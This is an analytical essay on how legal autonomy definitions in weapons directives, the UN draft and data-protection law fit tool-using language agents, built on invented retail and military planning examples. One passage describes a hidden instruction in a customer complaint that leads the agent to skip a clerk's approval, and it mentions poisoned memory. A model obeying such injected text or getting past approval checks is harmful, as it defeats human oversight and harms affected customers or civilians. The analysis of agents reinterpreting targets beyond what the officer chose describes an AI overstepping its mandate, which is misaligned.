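# Where legal definitions of autonomy break down for tool-using language agents

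## What a legal definition of autonomy does, and what a language agent is

A legal definition of autonomy is a passage in a law, regulation or military directive that sets out when a machine counts as acting on its own. Such definitions help determine which duties apply. The US directive on autonomy in weapons requires senior officials to review certain systems before the military develops or fields them. The European Union's AI Act, whose definition of an AI system mentions autonomy, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and European data protection law lets people contest some decisions made by a machine alone. When a duty depends on meeting a definition, a machine that falls slightly short is entirely exempt from that duty.

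These legal definitions now have to classify a newer kind of software, the language agent. A language agent is a system in which a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude) repeatedly chooses actions and receives the results until a task ends. It can query a database, make a payment, email a customer or hand part of the job to another agent. Whether the definitions still work depends on the conditions they set.

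### When a criterion discriminates

Most definitions combine several criteria, such as that a machine acts "without human intervention". One can treat a criterion as a function that takes a case and returns yes or no. It discriminates between two cases if it returns different answers for them, and it should do so for cases that the rule's drafters wanted to treat differently. The criterion "is a machine" returns yes for both a toaster and a fighter jet, but this is not a flaw, because drafters don't include it to tell them apart.

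Two simple machines help show how a criterion can fail. A thermostat switches the boiler on whenever the temperature falls below 19 degrees, all winter, without anyone approving each switch. A homing missile involves more human attention at the start, because its crew picks out a tank, locks the missile's seeker onto it and fires. The missile then steers itself as the tank moves.

A legal definition of autonomy can fail by including every case. Suppose "without human intervention" means that no person touches the machine between its input and its output. The thermostat, the missile and a spreadsheet formula all meet that definition. A legal duty based on it would cover nearly everything, and officials would probably enforce it by some unwritten standard.

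On a strict reading of the same words, any human contribution counts as intervention, so no case meets the definition and the duty never applies to anyone. Someone set the thermostat to 19 degrees, someone fired the missile, and someone typed the agent's instruction and could have stopped it.

Whether a system meets the criterion can also depend on how people describe it. The same missile "selects a target" if the description starts with the seeker, which picks one heat source out of a cluttered background, but not if it starts with the crew, who chose the tank. This is awkward in practice because the party that writes the description is often the party that would carry the duty.

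The failures above are a bigger problem than ordinary vagueness because they affect central cases. Every criterion also has borderline cases, but courts settle those one at a time. Whether a criterion fails depends on which cases it has to distinguish, so one that separated missiles from thermostats well may stop working when language agents are included. A definition can still work after one criterion fails if another criterion distinguishes the cases.

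### The parts of a language agent

Developers have no agreed definition of an agent either. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges this in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* and provisionally defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents.

The tools matter because a language model on its own only takes in text and puts out text. It cannot close an account, but it can produce a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs. Ordinary software around the model, called the scaffold, reads that text, checks whether the agent has permission, runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model receives next. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the same cycle, in which the model receives input and produces an action,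 and the tool's output comes back as new information. The scaffold also handles memory. It sends the model the record of the task so far at every round, and it can store notes for later tasks.

A subagent is another such loop that the first agent starts through a tool call. It has its own prompt and possibly its own permissions. The agent that splits up the work is the orchestrator. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani describes orchestrators that turn a backlog or a schedule into continuous work, so that a person steps in only when something fails. The user of an agent may therefore be another agent. The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* gives the example of a chatbot that passes its human user's medical question to a specialist agent, which makes the chatbot the specialist's user.

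### One run of a retailer's agent

In an invented example, a retailer gives its agent a one-line instruction, "reduce fraudulent refunds". The agent can read order and refund records, close customer accounts and start subagents. The retailer is the agent's principal, the organisation it acts for. A run, with invented numbers, might go as follows.

The scaffold sends the model a text containing the retailer's standing instructions, the list of tools and the one-line task. The model returns a plan to find the accounts with the most refunds, check them and close the bad ones. It also returns a tool call, a query for every account with more than five refunds in ninety days. The scaffold confirms that the agent may read these records, runs the query and adds the result, 412 accounts, to the text.

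On the next round, the model drops 260 of the 412 accounts from its plan because they had all returned the same model of kettle, which looks more like a faulty product than like fraud. That leaves 152 order histories to read. The model calls the tool that starts a subagent and passes on the 152 accounts with a new instruction, "mark accounts that show signs of refund abuse". The subagent runs its own loop and returns 31 names. The orchestrator's model then produces 31 calls to close accounts, and the scaffold carries them out. The run finishes when the model returns a short report with no further tool call.

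People set the aim, chose the tools and decided whether closures had to go through a clerk. But nobody at the retailer picked those 31 customers, set the threshold of five refunds, cleared the kettle buyers or wrote the instruction that the subagent received. The aim "Reduce fraudulent refunds" leaves almost everything open, whereas the thermostat's setting fixes what it will do at every temperature.

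The features of this agent sit in different places, and different people can change them.

| Feature | Where it sits | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| General sense of what refund fraud looks like | Model | The model's developer, through further training |
| Tendency to stop and ask when a request is unclear | Model, with some influence from the prompt | The developer, and partly the retailer |
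| Ability to close an account | Scaffold and permissions | The retailer's engineers |
| Compulsory pause for a clerk's approval | Scaffold and permissions | The retailer's engineers, perhaps with one setting |
| Notes from earlier runs | Scaffold's memory | The engineers, and the agent itself if it has a tool for that |
| The aim, "reduce fraudulent refunds" | Prompt | Whoever writes the instruction |
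| "Ask a clerk before you close an account" | Prompt | Whoever writes the instruction |

The table has two entries about asking a clerk, and they are very different safeguards. The sentence in the prompt makes the model more likely to ask, while the pause in the scaffold holds back every closure until the clerk clicks, whatever text the model produces. The two might look identical over a hundred runs but differ when, for example, a customer's complaint contains a hidden line telling the agent to skip the check. The model can follow that line because text from tools reaches it in the same stream as the retailer's instructions. Su and colleagues count such hijacking among the main threats to agents, along with poisoned memory, where a false note from one task affects later ones.

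So the model alone does not determine how autonomous the agent is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. On that view, a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day unattended. This seems right as engineering, but it makes agents harder to classify from outside. Anthropic supplies the model for thousands of customers' agents but has limited visibility into the systems around it. An agent that looks unattended in Anthropic's records may have a human reviewer elsewhere in the customer's system. The model's supplier and the customer could therefore give different but equally honest descriptions of the same agent.

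### A military planning agent

In a second, higher-stakes invented case, a headquarters gives a planning agent the instruction "keep the northern supply road open until morning". The agent's tools let it read sensor reports (such as radar tracks and written summaries of drone video), add entries to a list of nominated targets, and assign armed drones to those entries. It can also start subagents, perhaps one for each stretch of road. The weapons are on the drones, not the agent, and the drones fly to whatever coordinates they receive.

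The scaffold again mostly determines where people enter the process. An officer might approve nominations one by one, opening the sensor reports behind each. The officer might instead get a finished plan that assigns drones to forty nominations, with a single button to accept it. Or the scaffold might send assignments straight to the drones while the officer watches a screen and can halt everything. The model, the instruction and the drones are the same in all three cases. The homing missile's crew looked at a particular tank and chose it, whereas here someone has certainly chosen a road, but how far anyone has chosen the targets depends on which arrangement is used.

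### How long and how independently agents work in late 2026

The best-known measure of what agents can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. This length measures the task's difficulty. The agent usually finishes several times faster than a person would, so a "five-hour" agent need not run unattended for five hours. The figure describes a model and its scaffold together, since METR chooses a scaffold for each model before testing them.

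*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The models' judgment lags behind this progress. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR also had models design new evaluations for its researchers, and the staff found none of the evaluations useful.

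Companies' internal figures are closer to what a regulator would want to know because they measure human involvement. Of the two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI researchers gave agents in October, the agents completed 46% without human intervention, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Some of that rise may reflect better choices about what to delegate. Because most researchers ran several agents at once, each researcher's agents ran for an average total of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, which is more than one person can follow step by step. Among harder tasks, those in the four-to-eight-hour range, more than half of the successes between January and July needed at least one intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. People still set the research priorities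 and decide which results to pursue, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026).

The Rundown AI reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, where leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. An agent could lead a task in Anthropic's sense and still fail OpenAI's test, which requires that no one step in.

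Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks badly overstate real independence. Extrapolation from benchmark scores suggests that the leading models of September 2026 should complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the figure from OpenAI's internal use, which is about twelve minutes. METR's headline numbers use a 50% reliability threshold, which explains part of their distance from the twelve-minute figure, but the 133-fold gap is between benchmark and workplace results at the same 80% threshold. METR itself says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and a retailer's refund records are messy.

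The most detailed data on how much freedom users grant agents are almost a year old. In Anthropic's study, which covers late 2025 and early 2026, the median stretch of work by its coding agent lasted about 45 seconds, and one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. New users let the agent run with no approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they had not stopped watching. Across Anthropic's wider customer base, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way.

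In the same study, Claude rated nearly a million tool calls for autonomy and risk, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Routine checks on whether a computer system was still running averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Fetching patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Claude made these estimates with little information about the surrounding systems, but the pattern is plausible. A legal duty that applied only at high autonomy would cover the status checks but not the fetching of medical records.

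## Human selection of targets in weapons rules

Governments have spent more than a decade trying to define autonomy in weapons, and their definitions depend mainly on whether a person selected the target. This is easy to determine for a homing missile whose crew looked at a tank and chose it, but much harder for the military planning agent, which is told to keep a road open and can itself work out what to strike.

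### The Pentagon's categories

The main US text is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012, and the 2023 revision changed little. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the directive inadequate, found that the revision kept the original's basic structure and substance. Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the revision, told reporters it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense.

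Under the directive, an autonomous weapon system is one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Some are operator-supervised, meaning a person can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. These still count as autonomous because they continue if the person does nothing. A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The operator must be a person, so target selection by other software doesn't make a weapon semi-autonomous.

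Target selection means identifying a target, or a specific group of targets, to engage. A specific group is a discrete set, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flotilla, and not a general class of target or a type, such as one model of tank. A commander who sends missiles at the six tanks now crossing a bridge has therefore selected a group, but one who sends them at any tank of a certain model in the valley has not.

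The category matters because three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon system before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. Semi-autonomous systems are exempt from this review, as are some autonomous ones, such as operator-supervised systems that defend a base or a ship against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The category may also affect what the Pentagon reports to Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that the Pentagon must report every year, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapon systems it has approved and deployed.

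Systems in both categories need testing and a legal review, and their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase has no formal definition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the United States called it deliberately vague in a 2016 statement at the United Nations, because the right level of judgment depends on the setting.

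### Why cueing and prioritising count as semi-autonomous

A semi-autonomous weapon can automate nearly everything around the choice of target, as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select. The U.S. Department of Defense lists these functions as acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets, drawing an operator's attention to them, prioritising selected targets, timing the shot and steering the weapon at the end of its flight.

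There is a sensible case for defining autonomy by whether a person selects the target. Guided weapons have long automated much of the other work. If any of that automation made a weapon autonomous, a large share of ordinary missiles would need approval from three senior officials, and the review would no longer be limited to unusual cases. Target selection is also the natural point for a person to judge whether something is a military objective and whether the likely harm to civilians is acceptable.

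The directive treats selection broadly enough to include some weapons that find their target only after launch. Suppose a crew picks out six tanks, predicts where they will be in four minutes and fires a homing munition whose seeker will switch on above that spot. Nobody has chosen which of the six it will hit, or seen exactly what the seeker will detect. The munition is still semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures maximise the probability that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The crew directs the munition to those targets by setting when and where the seeker switches on, which leaves some chance of error.

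Even for conventional weapons, two parts of this scheme are weaker than they look. A machine may identify "potential targets" and remain semi-autonomous, but identifying a target "for engagement" counts as selection, which is reserved for the operator. Both acts can produce the same labeled set of coordinates, so the distinction depends on how the coordinates are used afterwards.

The other weakness is that the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what it can do, while that of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what people intend it to do. A drone that can choose its own targets, but whose operators always choose for it, fits both definitions. Anduril's Altius drones may be an example. According to Just Security, they can carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision to engage.

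Under the directive, the makers' intention decides the overlapping cases. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review only if its makers do not intend it to work autonomously in any mode, and the Pentagon's acquisition rules must require someone to document that finding. This test is workable when an autonomous mode is a distinct feature that an inspector can look for. In a language agent, a single setting in the scaffold may determine whether the agent waits for an officer or goes ahead, and an engineer can change that setting in a minute.

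### The update due in September 2026

The Pentagon may soon revise the 2023 text. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year after that. No revised directive appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 definitions remain the ones to test. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees of a change within 30 days, so Congress could learn of a revision before the public does.

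The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, but it contains no new definition of autonomy. Controllability is closer to supervision than to target selection, because a system could be entirely controllable in this sense and still pick every target itself. If the revised directive relied on controllability, it would matter less who chose the target.

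Some senators worry about the speed of the revision. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new text shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that any policy on this technology may be out of date six months later.

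### The United Nations draft

Diplomats in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) have been working on a separate definition under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The group's mandate is to draft elements of an agreement without deciding in advance what kind of agreement it will be. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated December 18, records wording that had the group's provisional consensus, all of which could still change until the whole text is final.

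The draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weaponry and other technology. The combination must be able to identify a target, select it and engage it, with no human operator intervening while it carries out those tasks. A system stays in the category even if a human operator set the parameters of the target, which matters a great deal for language agents.

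Under both the US directive and the UN draft, a homing missile is not autonomous if its crew picks out one tank for it to hit. The same missile is autonomous under both texts if the crew sends it after any tank of a certain model in the valley. Under the directive, a model of tank is a type and not a specific group, and under the draft, the crew has only set parameters.

On a natural reading, US policy and the UN draft classify a missile differently when its crew directs it to hit any tank in one particular formation. US policy treats the formation as a specific target group, so the missile is semi-autonomous. Under the UN draft, the crew has arguably set parameters, and the missile identifies and selects the tank it hits, which would make it a lethal autonomous weapon. A government could reply that the formation itself was the target, since the draft defines neither "target" nor "parameters".

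The UN draft covers a wider category than the US directive, but it prohibits only the systems that nobody could use lawfully, including those whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. For the rest, it lists measures that states should take, such as limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The US directive attaches a demanding review to its narrower category, so there was more reason to keep ordinary guided weapons out.

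### Four versions of the planning agent

The four versions of the planning agent below differ in what the officer contributes. In all four, the agent and its armed drones are assumed to form one weapon system. This assumption is open to dispute because the US directive excludes systems that are not weapons.

| What the officer contributes | What the agent does | US directive | UN draft |
|---|---|---|---|
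| A list of twelve vehicles, and the choice of which to strike | Ranks the twelve | Semi-autonomous | Outside the category |
| Approval of one proposal | Finds a vehicle and proposes it | Semi-autonomous | Probably outside |
| A description, "vehicles supporting this unit" | Finds the matches and sends drones | Unclear | Inside |
| An intended effect, "keep the road open until morning" | Decides what to strike, if anything, and sends drones | Autonomous | Inside |

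The Pentagon has discussed something similar to the ranking agent. A defense official said that staff might give a generative AI system a list of possible targets and ask which to strike first, with humans vetting the answer, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026). The directive's phrase "prioritizing selected targets" fits this only loosely, because it suggests that an operator has already decided to strike everything on the list and wants to know the order. With twelve candidates and only four drones, the ranking also influences which vehicles survive. Still, the officer can read all twelve entries and overrule the agent, so it makes sense to say that the officer selected the four.

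Selection means less when the agent proposes a single vehicle. If an agent goes through three hundred sensor reports and shows the officer one truck, with a paragraph explaining why it matters, this is cueing, so the system is semi-autonomous. The officer can refuse the truck but cannot choose any of the vehicles the agent passed over, and may not know they exist. The officer also reads an interpretation the agent has already written, whereas a radar operator using an older cueing system has to interpret a blip. In effect, the officer accepts a target rather than selecting one, and the directive has no separate category for that. Rules on automated decisions raise the same question of how far human acceptance can become a formality.

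"Selected by an operator" loses its meaning when the targets are "vehicles supporting this unit". A person can choose a group by pointing to its members or by stating a condition for membership. The phrase works for the directive's examples, a particular formation or flotilla, because both methods give the same result. Anyone looking at the formation can see which tanks are in it. Here the results can differ. The agent might find five fuel trucks, a repair van, two pickups that stopped near the command post and a lorry bringing bread from a bakery in town. The officer certainly had the fuel trucks in mind, but the bread lorry is on the list because the agent decided that delivering bread counts as support.

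A developer could argue that the officer selected the targets as a group, because the supporting vehicles of a particular unit form a discrete group. A critic could argue that the agent selected the individual vehicles, because "supporting vehicles" is a general class, which the glossary excludes. Both readings of the directive are reasonable, and which one applies depends on whether the description of the system starts with the unit or with the vehicles.

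A homing missile also applies a condition, such as a certain heat pattern, but engineers fix that condition before launch and can test which objects meet it. The agent decides what "supporting" means during the mission. It may also reword the instruction when it starts a subagent, as the retailer's agent did when it turned "reduce fraudulent refunds" into a narrower order about refund abuse. The UN draft handles this version better, since describing targets is clearly a way of setting parameters. It also recommends that a system not significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention. That measure could also cover the rewording, but the draft leaves open whether a paraphrase counts as a significant modification.

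Under both texts, only the agent clearly selects the target when it receives just an intended effect. The officer named no vehicle, group or type, so the agent could strike artillery within range of the road, a bridge that the enemy needs, or nothing at all.

If an engineer adds a screen that shows the agent's forty nominations and one button to accept them all, an operator now approves every target before a drone leaves. The system therefore becomes semi-autonomous under the US directive and probably falls outside the UN category. Under this criterion, an officer who compared twelve vehicles and an officer who accepted forty with one click have both "selected" targets, even though they differ greatly in how much of the choice they made themselves.

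### A formation that scatters after approval

A target selection that was clear when the operator made it can also become unclear before the weapon arrives. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks, which aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. The formation is a specific target group, so the swarm starts out semi-autonomous. By the time it arrives, the tanks have split up to find cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may now search for them one by one, or who would be responsible for an unlawful strike if it did.

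Suppose the formation had ten tanks, and six of the same model from another unit were hiding in the same woods. If the drones tracked each of the ten without a break, the commander's selection would still hold after the formation scattered. If they lost track, they could only look for tanks of the right model in roughly the right place. That is a type of target, which the directive expressly distinguishes from a specific group, so the swarm would go from semi-autonomous to autonomous in mid-flight with no change to its software or orders.

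A U.S. Department of Defense rule helps by requiring a system to stop or obtain further input from an operator if it cannot complete an engagement within limits consistent with the commander's intentions. A cautious developer would treat the scattering as such a case, but a less cautious one could say that the drones were still inside the approved area and time, and that every tank they hit was an enemy tank.

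A planning agent makes the less cautious reading more tempting. It could reason that three tanks entered a wood at 4:10, that video now shows two tanks there, and that these are probably two of the three. The inference might be quite good, but the link between the officer's selection and the target would then depend on it, and the directive sets no minimum probability for a correct match. Its provision on homing munitions requires procedures that "maximize the probability" of hitting only the selected targets, but the highest achievable probability could still be low.

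This matters even though an enemy tank is normally a lawful target whichever formation it came from, and the commander could have approved all enemy tanks in the area. A system that its makers intended for such an order would be autonomous and would normally need senior review. The brigade avoids that review by naming a formation, even if the drones end up doing the same thing. If the targets were supply trucks instead of tanks, a mistaken match could also lead to an attack on a civilian driver.

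### The definitions in the disputes of 2026

Officials and companies have relied heavily on this vocabulary during 2026. In February the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over the use of Anthropic's model Claude in "fully autonomous weapons", among other topics, according to Just Security. The directive's glossary doesn't define "fully autonomous". The phrase could refer to every autonomous weapon system, or only to those that no operator supervises. Two parties could therefore agree to exclude fully autonomous weapons and still disagree about whether that excludes a drone that picks its own targets while an operator watches and can stop it.

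Neither meaning would cover the use of Claude in the war with Iran. According to NOTUS, advanced AI systems such as Claude can help troops identify likely targets, and Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US campaign. That is an average of one attack every 86 seconds, but many officers were presumably working in parallel, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on a decision. If an operator approved each target, Claude was providing decision support, which a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover.

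The June memorandum gives suppliers less room to enforce their own definition. The White House ordered agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can block, disable or materially change an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, subject to limited waivers. A company that doubts whether a system is semi-autonomous can object before signing a contract, but would find it hard to act on those doubts afterwards.

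The verb "select" raises a similar problem in reports of a new targeting doctrine. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon approved the doctrine in April without publishing it. Under the existing doctrine, a human operator starts each action; under the new one, AI would start some steps under a human supervisor. A defense official assured Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools neither select nor strike targets autonomously. What this assurance rules out depends on what counts as selecting. If a person's approval is enough to make the selection human, the assurance would also hold for the agent that nominates forty targets for a person to approve with one button.

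Another official told NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator has always been "in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive contains no such requirement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. The 2023 directive's glossary defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further operator input after activation. The official's claim holds only if activating a weapon counts as being in the loop, a standard that nearly every weapon has met.

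### Clarification or a wider definition

Defenders of the directive think it needs clarification at most. Just Security wants the Pentagon to specify how tightly bounded a specific target group must be and which category newer systems fall into. One of its examples is what Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan and carry out multistep actions. Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, told NOTUS that the 2023 text was meant to adapt to new technology. He trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons, though he would like Congress to write into law the human role in decisions about force.

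Their best argument is that classifying a weapon as semi-autonomous changes less than critics assume. Such a weapon still needs testing, a legal review and room for human judgment, and the law of war applies whatever its label. Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) likewise maintains that human judgment has remained central to targeting in Iran, even though AI has changed how that judgment works.

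Critics reply that software already selects the targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system, and that the definition should cover it. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, says that the United States had not carried out precision strikes at such a rate in its modern history, and that at that pace technology may drive human decisions even where the guardrails are tight. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September also warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

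Early in the war, US forces mistakenly struck an Iranian girls' school that was labelled as a military facility. The strike is weak evidence for either side of the debate, though it is often mentioned. The reported cause was outdated data, and an officer who personally picked the building from the same records could have made the same mistake.

Clarifying the definition would solve some of the problems above. The Pentagon could rule, for example, that a group is specific only if an operator has seen its members, and only for as long as the weapon can track them. That would settle the cases of the scattered formation and the "vehicles supporting this unit". It would not change the case of forty nominations approved with a single button, which already clearly fits the definition of a semi-autonomous system. The critics seem to be right about that case, but they go too far if they mean that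 all decision support selects targets, since an officer who weighs twelve ranked vehicles against each other is still making the choice.

Congress is considering both approaches. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill would write the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, but NOTUS notes that the bill doesn't specify what that judgment would involve. A House proposal would do more about planning agents. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that it would require guidelines for AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. All four versions of the planning agent would fall under those guidelines, with or without an approval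 button. But an AI weather forecast for pilots might fall under them too, so officials would still have to decide which systems deserve close scrutiny.

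## Human intervention and approval in rules on automated decisions

Nominal human approval, like that of the officer who accepts forty targets with one click, is also a problem in civilian law. When a bank, an employer or a welfare office uses software to make a decision about someone, its duties under data protection law depend partly on whether a human took part. Read literally, the European rule exempts a decision if a human contributes anything at all. Newer laws in Britain and California also set conditions on what the human does.

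### The wording in Europe, Britain and California

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

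The word "solely" in Article 22 has long worried lawyers, according to Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. A bank could have an employee press a key at the end of an automated process and then argue that the process was no longer solely automated. European data protection authorities rejected this reading in guidance from 2018. They wanted oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, but Article 22 itself doesn't include that condition.

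The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states' June draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), describes the article as a right again but keeps a looser version of the contract exception, which a company could rely on even when a human could have made the same decision. The draft's explanation of the change does not address the word "solely".

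None of this is law yet. The Council agreed its position in October, but talks can start only once the Parliament has settled its own, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. In late November, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (Duball, 2026) still described the package as a proposal.

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The new rules took effect on February 5, 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that they replace a general prohibition with a more permissive system of safeguards. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention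 and contest it.

The British law doesn't specify what makes human involvement meaningful, although anyone judging it must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can also declare by regulation that particular kinds of case do or don't qualify. *Humans in the lead* (2026), by London's local government technology office (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, advises that a token check isn't enough and that a competent person should review the decision properly and in good time.

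California's rules are more specific. They cover technology that processes personal information and replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. As Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the text, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, and must review and analyse it. The reviewer also needs the authority to change the outcome, according to Clearwater's *CCPA's New Era*. The state's privacy agency, the CPPA, removed all mention of artificial intelligence from the rules but told commenters that the rules can still apply to it, so a business can't avoid them by calling its software an agent.

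### When a credit score is the decision

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) first ruled on the scope of Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely a person is to repay a loan and passes that score to banks.

A lender refused a loan to a consumer, OQ, on the basis of a SCHUFA score. OQ asked SCHUFA to explain the logic behind the score and to erase data, as Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* recounts. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weightings secret. The data protection authority in Hesse took no action against the company, so OQ sued. The administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

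SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. Verfassungsblog (2023) breaks Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be solely automated, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The dispute was about whether a score could be a "decision". Nobody disputed that software produced the score or that Article 22 can apply to the refusal of credit.

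The CJEU held that a credit score could itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that too low a score led to refusal "in almost all cases". In its own summary, the CJEU asks whether SCHUFA's clients, such as banks, give the score "a determining role" in granting credit. The Wiesbaden court believed they did. According to Michalsons, the case then went back to Wiesbaden to settle whether a German exemption allowed this kind of scoring.

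The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the refusal counted as a decision, the lender would owe OQ an explanation without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA, which did know, would have no duty to explain it under Article 22.

The judgment makes the final human step less important. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads it to mean that human involvement at the bank didn't matter, because the humans followed the score nearly every time. This reliance can be expressed as a conditional frequency, the share of people receiving a certain output who then suffer the outcome. For low SCHUFA scores, the share was close to 100%.

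The same calculation can be made for the retailer's agent. It closed 31 of the 412 accounts returned by its first query, or 7.5%, but it closed all 31 accounts that the subagent marked for refund abuse. On this reasoning, the subagent's marking is the decision, even if a clerk approved the closures afterwards. A court would have to extend SCHUFA to reach that result, because the judgment concerned a score that one company sent to another.

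However, the frequency alone can't show whether the clerk was careless. If the subagent is right about 30 of the 31 accounts, a clerk who studies every file will approve about 30, and one who studies none will approve all 31. The lender in SCHUFA might also have had good reasons to agree with the scores. The CJEU didn't need to consider this because it was deciding whether the score had a determining role, but a test of "meaningful" involvement has to distinguish between the two clerks.

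### Hundreds of choices and one approval

All of these rules fit a loan application well, because there is one applicant, one file and one answer, and an employee either considers the file or doesn't. The SCHUFA case involved a second stage, but still only one score and one answer.

A language agent makes many choices and can ask for approval at different points. In the retailer's run, the agent set the search threshold, dropped the kettle buyers, wrote the subagent's instruction and used the subagent to judge 152 order histories. A clerk's approval might cover any of the following.

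| What the clerk approves | What the clerk sees | What the clerk doesn't review |
|---|---|---|
| Each tool call | The query, the order to the subagent, each closure | Choices that involve no tool call, such as dropping the kettle buyers |
| The plan | "Find the accounts with the most refunds, check them, close the bad ones" | The threshold, the evidence and the names |
| A class of actions | A standing rule that the agent may close accounts marked for abuse | Every individual closure |
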